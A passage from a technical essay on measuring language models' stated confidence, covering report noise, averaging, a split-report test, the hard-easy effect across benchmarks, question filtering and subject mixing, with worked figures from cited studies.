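2. In a new conversation, show the model the question and its saved answer, and ask for the probability that the answer is correct.
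3. Repeat step 2 several times with exactly the same prompt.
4. Repeat it with other wordings and scales, for example by asking for a number from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, or for the probability that the answer is wrong.

Step 3 measures the random variation under one prompt, and step 4 adds the variation from changing the prompt. Step 3 only works if the model picks its words partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the repeats are nearly identical and the noise seems to vanish.

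The answer has to stay fixed because confidence refers to a particular answer. If a model says "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.9 and later "Sydney" with 0.6, the difference may reflect a sensible judgment about two answers rather than noise. Answers often change when the prompt is reworded. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". Depending on the question set, 12% to 36% of the prompts led to an answer with a different meaning.

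The prompt should also attribute the answer to the same source every time, because models tend to be less confident in an answer presented as the user's.

### Errors that recur every time

Repeats reveal only the errors that change from one report to the next. If a misleading clue in a question always adds 0.15 to the model's confidence, that error is part of the underlying estimate and repeats won't reveal it. If the prompt's wording added the 0.15 instead, confidence would vary across differently worded prompts.

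A model can repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. Meyer and colleagues had two models answer trivia questions three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated its original mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variation researchers miss by repeating a single setup. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, running each of 12 task designs three times. The designs differed in whether the model judged both categories together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation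 of 0.4 percentage points between runs and 5.6 points between designs.

Confidence also depended on the design. All seven models were less confident when given six tweets at a time, by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language. Some of this drop may come from changes in the labels, which Reiter and colleagues didn't hold fixed. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

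The models' confidence matched their consistency better than it matched their agreement with people. For offensive language, the ECE was 0.050 when labels were scored against the same model's labels under another design, but 0.160 when they were scored against the human majority's labels.

### How much reports on a fixed answer vary

Meyer and colleagues also tested the models with fixed answers. They showed each model its answers to the 99 trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be true. Then they asked again with two equivalent prompts, one that reworded the question and one that asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

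| Model and prompt | Mean change | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, reworded | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reworded | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

A user who double-checks every answer with stated confidence below 0.8 would therefore treat 4% to 9% of the answers differently depending on the prompt. The researchers attribute these changes to the wording alone. That is reasonable for DeepSeek Flash, which ran at a temperature of zero. Sonnet couldn't be run at that setting, so its changes also include ordinary random variation, and the researchers can't separate the two without repeats of the same prompt.

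If the changes are roughly normal and come equally from both reports, the noise in each report has a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.07. But how a model is asked for its confidence can also shift the average. When DeepSeek Flash rated its answers in a separate call, its mean confidence was 0.776 and its accuracy was 0.909. The confidence it had stated with those answers was well calibrated.

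Xia and colleagues varied the confidence question more widely. Their seven versions used three numerical scales, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and two lists of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Across the versions, the confidence in an answer had an average standard deviation of 0.087. The average was 0.014 when they reworded only the instruction for answering.

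The larger figure is close to the noise of 0.08 in the preceding section's example, but not all of it would flatten a curve. The researchers converted the phrases to fixed numbers, with "Almost Certain" counting as 0.95. This lowers every report that would otherwise be 1.0 by the same 0.05 instead of scattering the reports. The format matters in other studies too, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stated confidence isn't a stable property of a model.

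Low noise isn't always a good sign, since a model that states 0.95 for every answer has none. The amount of noise therefore means little without the spread of the estimates. In tests by Xia and colleagues, stated confidence differed on average by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers.

### The correlation between two reports

The correlation between repeated reports takes both into account. Let the two reports on an answer be

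c₁ = t + e₁ and c₂ = t + e₂

where t is the underlying estimate, as in the preceding section's error model. If the two errors have the same variance and are independent of t and of each other, the reports have only t in common, so their covariance is var(t). Their correlation is then

corr(c₁, c₂) = var(t)/(var(t) + var(e)) = L

The correlation between two sets of confidence reports on the same questions, c₁ and c₂, equals the slope that noise alone would give the curve of a model with calibrated estimates. In the example with a slope of 0.69, the two sets would also correlate at 0.69. Their differences give the variance of the noise, e, because var(c₁ − c₂) = 2 var(e).

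If the curve's slope is lower than the correlation between repeated reports, noise explains only part of the flattening. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the slope the curve would have without noise. The best-fitting line for the invented data set of 1,000 answers has a slope of 0.58, so noise could explain all of the flattening if repeated reports correlated at 0.58. If they correlated at 0.90, the slope without noise would be 0.58/0.90 = 0.64, and the model's underlying estimates would still be too extreme.

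Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, made a similar comparison for people. They calculated how overconfident people would look if their true judgments were perfectly calibrated and only random error disturbed them, and found that the actual overconfidence was clearly greater. Their model, which was more elaborate than a correlation, assumed that people sort a fluctuating sense of confidence into response categories whose boundaries also fluctuate. The excess overconfidence came from boundaries that weren't extreme enough, so people used the extreme categories too readily.

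Their data were part of an experiment that Ariely and colleagues later reported in full. In it, 64 people judged 200 statements about which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and they judged each statement twice. A person's repeated reports correlated at 0.66 on average, so noise alone would give a slope of about 0.66. The actual slope can be inferred from the average Brier score, which was 0.252. When half the statements are true and the average confidence is close to 0.5, as it was here,

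Brier score = 0.25 + var(c)(1 − 2 × slope)

A score above 0.25 therefore means that the slope was below 0.5, flatter than noise alone would make it. People may have remembered their earlier reports, though, which would raise the correlation and make the noise look smaller than it was.

### Averaging several reports

Averaging k independent reports divides the noise variance by k, so the slope becomes

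var(t)/(var(t) + var(e)/k)

In the previous section's example, averaging four reports cuts the noise variance from 0.0064 to 0.0016, which raises the slope from 0.69 to 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0016) = 0.90.

| Reports averaged | Slope | Share correct at an average of 0.80 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.004 |

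If half of the noise variance came from errors that recur in every report, averaging four reports would raise the slope only to 0.78, and averaging more could not raise it above 0.82. Averaging repeats of one prompt also leaves the mean gap unchanged. *REHEARSE* (2025) likewise criticizes methods that draw several samples per question because they smooth out the variation but generally leave the miscalibration.

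For people, the evidence on averaging is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites several studies in which it helped, including one by Vul and Pashler (2008), who found that the average of two estimates from the same person was more accurate than a single estimate. In the city experiment, however, Ariely and colleagues found that averaging a person's two reports barely helped, lowering the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.250. Averaging reports from two people lowered it to 0.234.

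The small improvement from averaging one person's two reports is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.66 between them. Averaging two reports always lowers the Brier score by a quarter of their mean squared difference, so a fall of 0.002 implies that the reports typically differed by about 0.09. But people used the whole scale, with many reports at 0, 50 and 100%, so with a correlation of 0.66 their two reports must typically have differed by more than 0.2. Averaging them should then have lowered the score by at least 0.01. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that averaging one person's reports is useless.

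Averaging different people's judgments cancels noise and can also combine their different knowledge. Ariely and colleagues also reanalysed the judgments of 60 Swedish students about facts such as the populations of countries. The Brier score fell from 0.174 for individuals to 0.142 for the average of all 60. But the averages were too cautious, so calibration got worse, and the squared distance from the diagonal rose from 0.009 to 0.056. If nearly everyone leans towards the same answer for partly different reasons, that answer is more likely to be right than their average confidence suggests. Averaging the reports of different models could have the same effect.

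Averaging over prompts has improved calibration, though not just by cancelling noise. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) gave small open models each maths problem with five prompts that ranged from cautious to confident. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, the ECE was 0.215 with a single neutral prompt and 0.105 with the mean of all five. For Mistral-7B on a harder set, averaging lowered it from 0.768 to 0.174.

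Noise can't explain the second result. With the neutral prompt, Mistral-7B stated about 95% confidence on average but was right on 18% of the problems, and averaging repeats would have left that gap. The cautious prompts probably lowered the stated confidence. The models also solved each problem again for every prompt, so the method could choose among several answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 76% to 90%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging over reworded instructions also helped models that control robots, and that more wordings generally helped more.

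Combining confidence with agreement was less successful. Meyer and colleagues averaged each stated confidence with the share of three new answers that matched the original. The Brier score fell from 0.042 to 0.040 for DeepSeek Flash and rose from 0.049 to 0.069 for Claude Sonnet 5, but chance could explain both changes.

Several estimates from one reply can't replace separate reports, because the model sees its earlier numbers as it writes the later ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described to GPT-6.1 Sol a keen hiker who lists birds in a notebook, and asked how likely he was to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club. The model said 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.9%. The five numbers look more like a spread around a single estimate than five independent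 estimates.

Asking for weights can even make the estimates worse. On problems where the correct probability follows from the numbers given, asking for five estimates with weights produced an average error 2.75 percentage points higher than asking for five without. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the averaging didn't cause the increase. Jhang tested probabilities of events, though, not models' confidence in their own answers.

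### The split-report test

An ordinary calibration curve uses the same report to group the answers and to judge their calibration, so the same noise affects both. To avoid this, researchers can group the answers by one report and compare the share correct in each group with the mean of a second, independent report.

The error model shows why this works. The noise in the second report is unrelated to the first report, so it averages zero in every group:

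E(c₂ | c₁) = E(t | c₁) + E(e₂ | c₁) = E(t | c₁)

Let a(t) be the true accuracy of answers with an underlying estimate of t. The share correct in a group is then

P(correct | c₁) = E(a(t) | c₁)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

E(c₂ | c₁) − P(correct | c₁) = E(t − a(t) | c₁)

The right-hand side is the average bias of the underlying estimates in the group, which is zero if they are calibrated. The derivation doesn't require a normal distribution or the same amount of noise at every level. The three models in the table have identical ordinary curves, with a share correct of 0.74 at a stated confidence of 0.80.

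| Cause of the gap | First report | Mean second report | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Noise, half of whose variance recurs | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Estimates too extreme, no noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The difference between the first report and the mean second report is the part of the gap that comes from independent noise. The rest of the gap, between the mean second report and the share correct, is bias.

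Epidemiologists use the same idea to study blood pressure and disease. They group people by one reading, then use each group's average on a later reading as its usual blood pressure, because people with a very high first reading tend to have a lower one the next time. This corrects a flattening they call regression dilution. The comparison by Budescu and colleagues has the same purpose, but it needs a full model of how people choose their responses, while the split-report test needs only two reports and a graded answer.

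Swapping the roles of the two reports and averaging the results makes better use of the data, but the test still needs many answers. With 200 answers in a group, the standard error is about 0.03, as large as the bias in the table's middle row. Meyer and colleagues collected the right kind of data for this test, but eight or nine wrong answers per model are too few.

The test counts any error that both reports share as bias. That is right if the error comes from the model misjudging the question, but misleading if it comes from the prompt. Using a different wording for the second report removes some of these shared errors, but the new wording may shift all the reports up or down, as the separate call did for DeepSeek Flash. Researchers should check the mean gap for each wording before interpreting the result.

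A model that reasons before it reports its confidence may work through the question again and find a mistake in the saved answer. Its second report is then lower because of that mistake, so the difference between the reports isn't just noise.

The split-report test also fails near the ends of the scale, where errors don't average zero. In the preceding section's example of reports capped at 1.00, the second report averages 0.925 whether the first was 0.85 or 1.00, while 95% of the answers are right. The test comes closer to the truth than the ordinary curve, but it still shows 2.5 points of underconfidence at both levels, all caused by the cap.

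This may matter less if reports vary little near 0 and 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people's repeated judgments vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern in models' token probabilities. But small variation near 1 doesn't rule out the problem, because capping reports at 1 also reduces their variation.

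## Comparing curves across question sets of different difficulty

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is 0 on a test where it gets 90% of the questions right, and 0.60 on a test where it gets 30% right. The model and its stated confidence are the same on both tests, so the difference in ECE comes entirely from the questions.

Difficulty can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model states 90% confidence on every question, another states 50% on every question, and both get 90% right on an easy test and 45% right on a hard one. The first model has the lower ECE on the easy test (0 against 0.40), while the second has the lower ECE on the hard test (0.05 against 0.45).

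Michael and colleagues found something similar when they tested GPT-o3 and Llama-3.1-70B. On science questions, Llama had an ECE of 0.04 and GPT-o3 had 0.15. On true-or-false trivia, Llama had 0.12 and GPT-o3 had 0.04. GPT-o3's average confidence was 83% on both sets, far below its 98% accuracy on the science questions but close to its 86% accuracy on the trivia.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

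The hard-easy effect is a pattern of overconfidence on hard question sets and less overconfidence, or underconfidence, on easy ones. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments with two-option questions, people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident where they got more. To measure the effect, researchers plot each question set's mean gap against its accuracy and fit a line. The slope is 0 if average confidence rises point for point with accuracy, and −1 if it doesn't change with accuracy.

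Juslin and colleagues argued that psychologists had been too quick to treat a negative slope as a sign of biased thinking, because the limits of the scale, chance errors in accuracy and regression to the mean can all produce one.

The limits of the scale matter because people choosing between two options state a confidence between 50% and 100%. Their mean gap therefore can't be negative if they get half the questions right, or positive if they get them all right. Random errors can only move reports near either end towards the middle. With the noise variance of 0.02 that Juslin and colleagues estimated, this effect alone gives a slope of −0.22, with a mean gap of about +0.06 at 50% accuracy and −0.06 at 100%.

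Chance errors in measured accuracy affect both axes, because the vertical axis shows confidence minus accuracy and the horizontal axis shows accuracy. If luck raises measured accuracy by five percentage points, the plotted point moves five to the right and five down. Juslin and colleagues give an example of four groups of answers, each with a true accuracy and a confidence of 75%. If their measured accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the groups fall on a line with a slope of exactly −1, even though none of them is miscalibrated. The remedy, which they took from Klayman and colleagues (1999), is to measure accuracy on one half of the questions and the mean gap between confidence and accuracy on the other half.

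Regression to the mean remains even with unlimited data. Average confidence and true accuracy are imperfectly correlated across topics, so a topic picked for its low accuracy will usually have less extreme average confidence. This mismatch would reappear in a new sample of questions from the same topic.

Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for the first two problems. The slope was −0.63 in the original data, −0.41 after correcting for the limits of the scale, −0.42 after splitting the questions instead, and −0.20 after both corrections. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a slope as steep as −0.47. Juslin and colleagues also warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

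The slope also depends on which variable goes on the horizontal axis. In one review of 130 data sets, plotting the mean gap against accuracy gave a clearly negative slope, but plotting it against average confidence gave a slope close to zero. Average confidence is less noisy than accuracy, so chance tilts the line less.

### How large an effect a calibrated judge would show

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), showed that even a perfectly calibrated judge would almost always produce the effect. In Merkle's model, the reported confidence is the true probability t of being right plus noise with variance σ². If a test has K questions, drawn at random from the same pool as every other test, then from one test to the next

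var(accuracy) = [E(t(1 − t)) + var(t)]/K

var(average confidence) = [var(t) + σ²]/K

The hard-easy effect must appear if average confidence varies less than accuracy, and this is true whenever

σ² < E[t(1 − t)]

When t is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of the noise variance in people's reports range from 0.015 to 0.03, so the condition holds easily. With a more realistic distribution, in which many answers are either certain or pure guesses, the right-hand side is 0.145. The noise variance could exceed the right-hand side only on tests where the judge is nearly certain about every question, and such tests are useless for studying confidence.

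The condition is sufficient but not necessary. As long as the noise averages zero and is independent of everything else, it drops out of the covariance between accuracy and confidence, and the slope is

−E[t(1 − t)]/(E[t(1 − t)] + var(t))

For the even spread, the slope is −0.167/0.1875 = −0.89, regardless of how noisy the reports are or how long the tests are. Judges whose reports are unrelated to the questions also show the effect, with a slope of −1. Merkle concludes that we can't tell how good a judge is from the presence of the effect.

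This conclusion depends on tests differing only because of which questions happened to be drawn, but AI benchmarks differ much more than that. Suppose the true accuracies of several benchmarks have a standard deviation of 0.20, and that E[t(1 − t)] is still 0.167 within each. With 20 questions per benchmark, a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of about −0.17. With 1,000 questions, the slope would be about −0.004, because luck would hardly affect the measured accuracy. A steep slope across large benchmarks therefore needs another explanation.

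### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues looked for the hard-easy effect in five reasoning models and six chat models, and preregistered their main analyses. The table shows their published results, averaged over all eleven models.

| Question set | Questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfident models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% | 10 |
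| HaluEval, rating answers supplied by the researchers | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | 11 |
| LifeEval, predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | 7 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| SAT reading questions | 173 | 82% | 94% | 1 |
| SciQ, science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | 1 |

The overall averages, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, depend on the weight given to each question set. Using the figures in the table, weighting all six sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, while weighting every question equally gives 81% and 72%. The models are overconfident by seven to nine points in each case, but a study with more reading and science questions could have found underconfidence.

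HaluEval's 52% is little guide to difficulty, because it is just the share of correct answers that the researchers supplied. LifeEval also needs separate treatment. On the four remaining sets, accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%, while average confidence stayed between 82% and 92%. Confidence was lowest on the reading questions, where the models' accuracy was high. The slope across these four sets is about −0.9. Four points are too few to estimate it precisely, but the differences in accuracy are too large to be luck.

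The problem is clearer in individual models. GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, though it did much worse on the puzzles. It got 36% of the puzzles right with an average confidence of 86%, and 93% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 79%.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% right, and all but GPT-o3 had an average confidence within five points of their accuracy. The other seven models averaged 37% correct with a confidence of 78%. This test alone is weak evidence that the three well-calibrated models are better at estimating their own accuracy than the seven, because a model that could solve the puzzles would have looked just as well calibrated if it had stated 97% for every answer.

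### LifeEval and the noise explanation

Question sets usually differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and states its confidence that the guess is within five years. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age and the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

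The researchers calculate a guess's true probability of being right from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, rather than checking the guess against a real person's death. For a guess of k with a permitted error of r years, they multiply the chance of surviving to each age i from k − r to k + r by the chance of dying at that age, then add up the results. This removes the chance errors in accuracy that tilt the line in ordinary comparisons.

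When the permitted error was one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When the permitted error was 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82 points.

Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence follows the true probability and 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 with an average confidence of 80%, so it behaved almost exactly like a model that always states 80%.

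Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. But memorization can't explain the whole difference, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.18 and just one of its responses showed such signs. When the researchers kept only responses with no sign of the tables, the averages were 0.20 and 0.73, almost the same as before.

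Michael and colleagues write that the hard-easy effect arises "because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy". Whether noise can explain the effect depends on the kind of noise. If the model's estimates were right and its reports varied randomly around them, the errors would average out over the hundreds of reports at each level of difficulty. The average report on the hardest questions would then be 9.6%, not 34.2%. Mean-zero noise flattens a curve grouped by stated confidence, but it can't shift the average reports when questions are grouped by true probability.

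Noise near the ends of the scale doesn't average zero, because reports can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. But this effect is too small to explain an average of 34.2% on the hardest questions. With a standard deviation of 0.14, which Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, noise would raise the average on those questions from 9.6% to about 12% and lower the average on the easiest questions from 92% to about 90%. Raising the average on the hardest questions to 34.2% would require a standard deviation of about 0.95, which would make the reports nearly random.

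Shrinkage towards a typical value fits much better. The averages for the hardest and easiest questions lie on the line

stated confidence = 0.29 + 0.56 × true probability

which is what one would see if the models moved every estimate 44% of the way towards 66%. Two points always lie on some line, so this is a description and not a test of the idea.

Shrinkage can be sensible when the evidence is imprecise, and stated confidence then stays calibrated. The reasoning models came fairly close to this, with an average ECE of 0.037. The chat models had an average ECE of 0.150 and were overconfident by 14 points overall, so imprecise evidence can't fully explain their shrinkage. The question also states the permitted error, and a model needs little knowledge to see that it is unlikely to guess a stranger's age at death to within a year. A habit of stating middling to high confidence seems a better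 explanation.

LifeEval has only one kind of question, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, and the models tested on it have since been replaced. But its design would work for newer models, in any field where the true probabilities are known.

### Questions kept because models failed them

Some benchmarks are hard because their makers removed the questions that models could answer. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam this way. Contributors first put each question to several leading models. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Expert reviewers then narrowed these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

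A filter like this lowers accuracy without changing what the model says about each question. Take a perfectly calibrated model, and suppose a question that it gets right is k times as likely to survive the filter as one it gets wrong. Among the surviving questions, the accuracy at a stated confidence of c is

ck/(ck + 1 − c)

The filter multiplies the odds of being right by k. If k is 0.1, answers stated at 50% are right 9% of the time, those at 80% are right 29% of the time, and those at 90% are right 47% of the time. The whole curve falls below the diagonal, even though the model was calibrated on the unfiltered questions. If a model took part in the filtering and always gives the same answers, both k and its accuracy are zero on written questions.

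This matches the results at the benchmark's release, when eight models got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with root-mean-square calibration errors of 73% to 89%. For seven of them, stating 90% confidence on every answer would have given an error within four points of the published figure. The errors therefore show that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect how hard these questions were for them. We can't tell from these errors how the same models would do on an ordinary set of expert questions.

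The release paper argues that the models should have recognized their uncertainty, given how badly they did. This is fair if the questions look unusually hard, since a model could learn to lower its confidence on obscure graduate-level problems. But a model that doesn't know the questions were filtered to keep the ones it got wrong can't adjust its confidence for the difficulty the filter adds.

A model can also get a low calibration error on a very hard test by stating low confidence in every answer. If it stated 0% each time and got 2.7% of the answers right, its calibration error would be 2.7%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar point about using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and an error of 100% if they are all correct.

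The filter has less effect on newer models, because their mistakes only partly overlap with those of the models used for filtering. On Zhai and colleagues' corrected version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro got 48% right with a calibration error of 49%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 47% right with a calibration error of 32%. Both answered the same questions and did about equally well, so difficulty can't explain the difference in calibration error.

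The open problems that Khaitan and colleagues gave to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra were also selected for difficulty, since a problem stays open only if everyone who has tried it has failed. If the model's forecasts had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of solving nine or fewer of the 87 problems would have been about 10⁻²⁴. The selection does little to excuse this overconfidence, because the model knew that the problems were open and a good forecast would have taken that into account. The researchers found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

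In the 1990s, some psychologists suspected that writers of general-knowledge quizzes tended to select surprising facts, for which a sensible guess is wrong. Researchers can instead define a domain, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw questions from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets with selected questions and 35 with randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore nine percentage points in the first group and one in the second.

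Critics replied that the random questions were simply easier. So Juslin and colleagues compared data sets matched for accuracy, all below 70%. Overconfidence was ten points with selected questions and five with random ones. Selection therefore increased overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty, though some overconfidence remained with random questions.

### Subjects with opposite errors

A model can look well calibrated on a benchmark that covers several subjects even if it is poorly calibrated in each of them. In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, the model gave 300 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and got 246 right. Suppose 150 were about history, with 141 right, and 150 were about law, with 105 right. The model would then be underconfident by four points in history and overconfident by 20 in law, but the pooled curve would show only the average, an overconfidence of eight points.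 A larger share of history questions would move the point towards the diagonal, and a benchmark with only law questions would move it to 0.70.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* gives a real example, using probabilities that the model computed instead of stated confidence. The model, Laya, chooses from a list of options. On 270 questions with 12 options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. On 681 questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy 69%. The ECE was 0.073 when all 1,065 questions were pooled, but the average of the ECEs of the separate groups was 0.143. (Small groups inflate this average somewhat, because chance raises their ECE.)

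Pooling the groups also led to a bad correction. A single adjustment for all questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the two main groups needed corrections in opposite directions. Adjusting each group separately lowered the average of their ECEs to 0.073.

A model's overall calibration figure for stated confidence can change with the benchmark's mix of question types. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics. One model's miscalibration came mostly from severe overconfidence on spatial and word-lookup questions, yet it was slightly underconfident on questions nobody could know the answer to.

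To compare two benchmarks with different mixes of subjects, one can compute a curve for each subject on each benchmark, then average the curves using the same subject weights for both. Each subject needs enough answers for this to work. It is best to choose the subjects before looking at the results, because with enough ways to divide the questions, some group will look badly calibrated by chance.

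### What the curve should be compared with

Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that the diagonal is often the wrong standard for judging whether someone is overconfident. Suppose a person's estimates are as good as the evidence allows. If we looked only at the questions they got wrong, their accuracy would be 0% and their average confidence would be well above that. They would look badly overconfident, but only because we used the answer key to choose the questions. The same thing happens to a lesser degree when we pick out a test because the score was unusually low.

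To measure this, Dorst simulated a forecaster who knows the exact bias of every coin in a collection. The coins' probabilities of landing heads are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the forecaster always predicts heads and states the true probability as its confidence. Over all rounds, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But its average confidence was only 77% in rounds where 90% of the predictions came true, and 72.7% in rounds where 60% came true. The coins in a round with few heads tend to be somewhat less biased toward heads, which the forecaster can take into account, but most of the shortfall is due to chance, which no forecaster could have predicted.

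The simulation and the formula describe the same effect. These coins have the same distribution as the questions in the first example from Merkle, where the slope was −0.89. With that slope, confidence moves only 0.11 points for each point of accuracy, which gives confidence of 76.7% and 73.3% for Dorst's two cases.

Dorst therefore recommends that researchers describe how the test came about, simulate how a rational forecaster would do on it, and compare the real curve with the simulated one. The distance between the two curves is the evidence of irrational confidence.

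To test this, Dorst gave 200 Americans 20 randomly chosen pairs of large US cities each and asked which city in each pair had more inhabitants. On pairs that fewer than 75% of people got right, average confidence was 75% and accuracy 45%. On the other pairs, confidence was 85% and accuracy 92%. The simulated curves for a perfect forecaster missed the diagonal in the same directions but were steeper than the real ones. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the forecaster's confidence made the simulated curves match the real ones much better.

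Dorst points out a serious weakness in that model. Accuracy was 51.5% or lower in only 183 of 8 million simulated rounds, while real people got 45% on the hard pairs. Luck on independent questions can't produce such a low score. Dorst then let the quality of the evidence vary from round to round, so that everything the forecaster knew about a topic could be misleading at once. This version fitted well with smaller random errors. Dorst had built it before running the study, but realized only after seeing the results that it suited the test.

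I find the general argument convincing, but the last version could excuse almost any curve, because it can assume that misleading evidence is as common as the data require. Checking it takes results from outside the test. If a model's evidence is misleading on some topics and too weak on others by chance, its overconfidence and underconfidence should roughly balance over many topics that the researchers didn't choose for their difficulty. A model that is overconfident on nearly all of them has a general tendency toward overconfidence.

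Luck also matters much less on a large benchmark than in Dorst's rounds. A calibrated model with an expected accuracy of 75% will score between about 72% and 78% on 1,000 independent questions, so a score of 45% needs a different cause. For benchmarks of this size, the important part of Dorst's advice is to model how the questions were chosen:

- If the researchers drew the questions at random from a defined domain and plot all of them, a calibrated model should lie on the diagonal, apart from chance.
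- If they kept questions that other models had failed, they should put a calibrated model through the same filter and compare the real curve with the result. The formula for k does this once k is known. To estimate it, they can run the new model on a random sample of the discarded questions as well.
- If they want separate curves for hard and easy questions, they should sort the questions by something other than the answers they are about to plot, such as the model's accuracy on the same questions in an earlier run.

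Sorting questions by difficulty can move a calibrated model's points off the diagonal. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in one half of a test and 60% in the other, but can't tell the two kinds apart. If it states 75% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole test, but underconfident by 15 points on the easy half and overconfident by 15 on the hard half. The separate curves show that the model lacks information about difficulty, which is a limitation, but 75% is the best confidence it could state without that information.

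## Checking whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A model that states 75% confidence on every question and gets 75% of them right lies exactly on the diagonal, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Anyone with the answer key can produce this result on purpose by replacing every stated confidence with the overall accuracy. In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, where the overall accuracy is 0.782, this would lower the ECE from 0.066 to 0. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls this kind of change "absurd" because the ECE becomes perfect while the information about individual cases disappears.

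The original confidence numbers did contain some information about which answers were wrong. A user who checked the 300 answers with a stated confidence of 0.5 or 0.7 would find 96 of the 218 errors, whereas checking 300 answers at random would find about 65.

### The counts along the horizontal axis

A calibration curve gives a confidence level with nine answers as much space as one with 900, so readers also need the number of answers at each level. If nearly all the answers are at one level, most of the curve describes cases a user will rarely see. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that only 3% to 13% of small models' responses stated confidence below the top of the scale.

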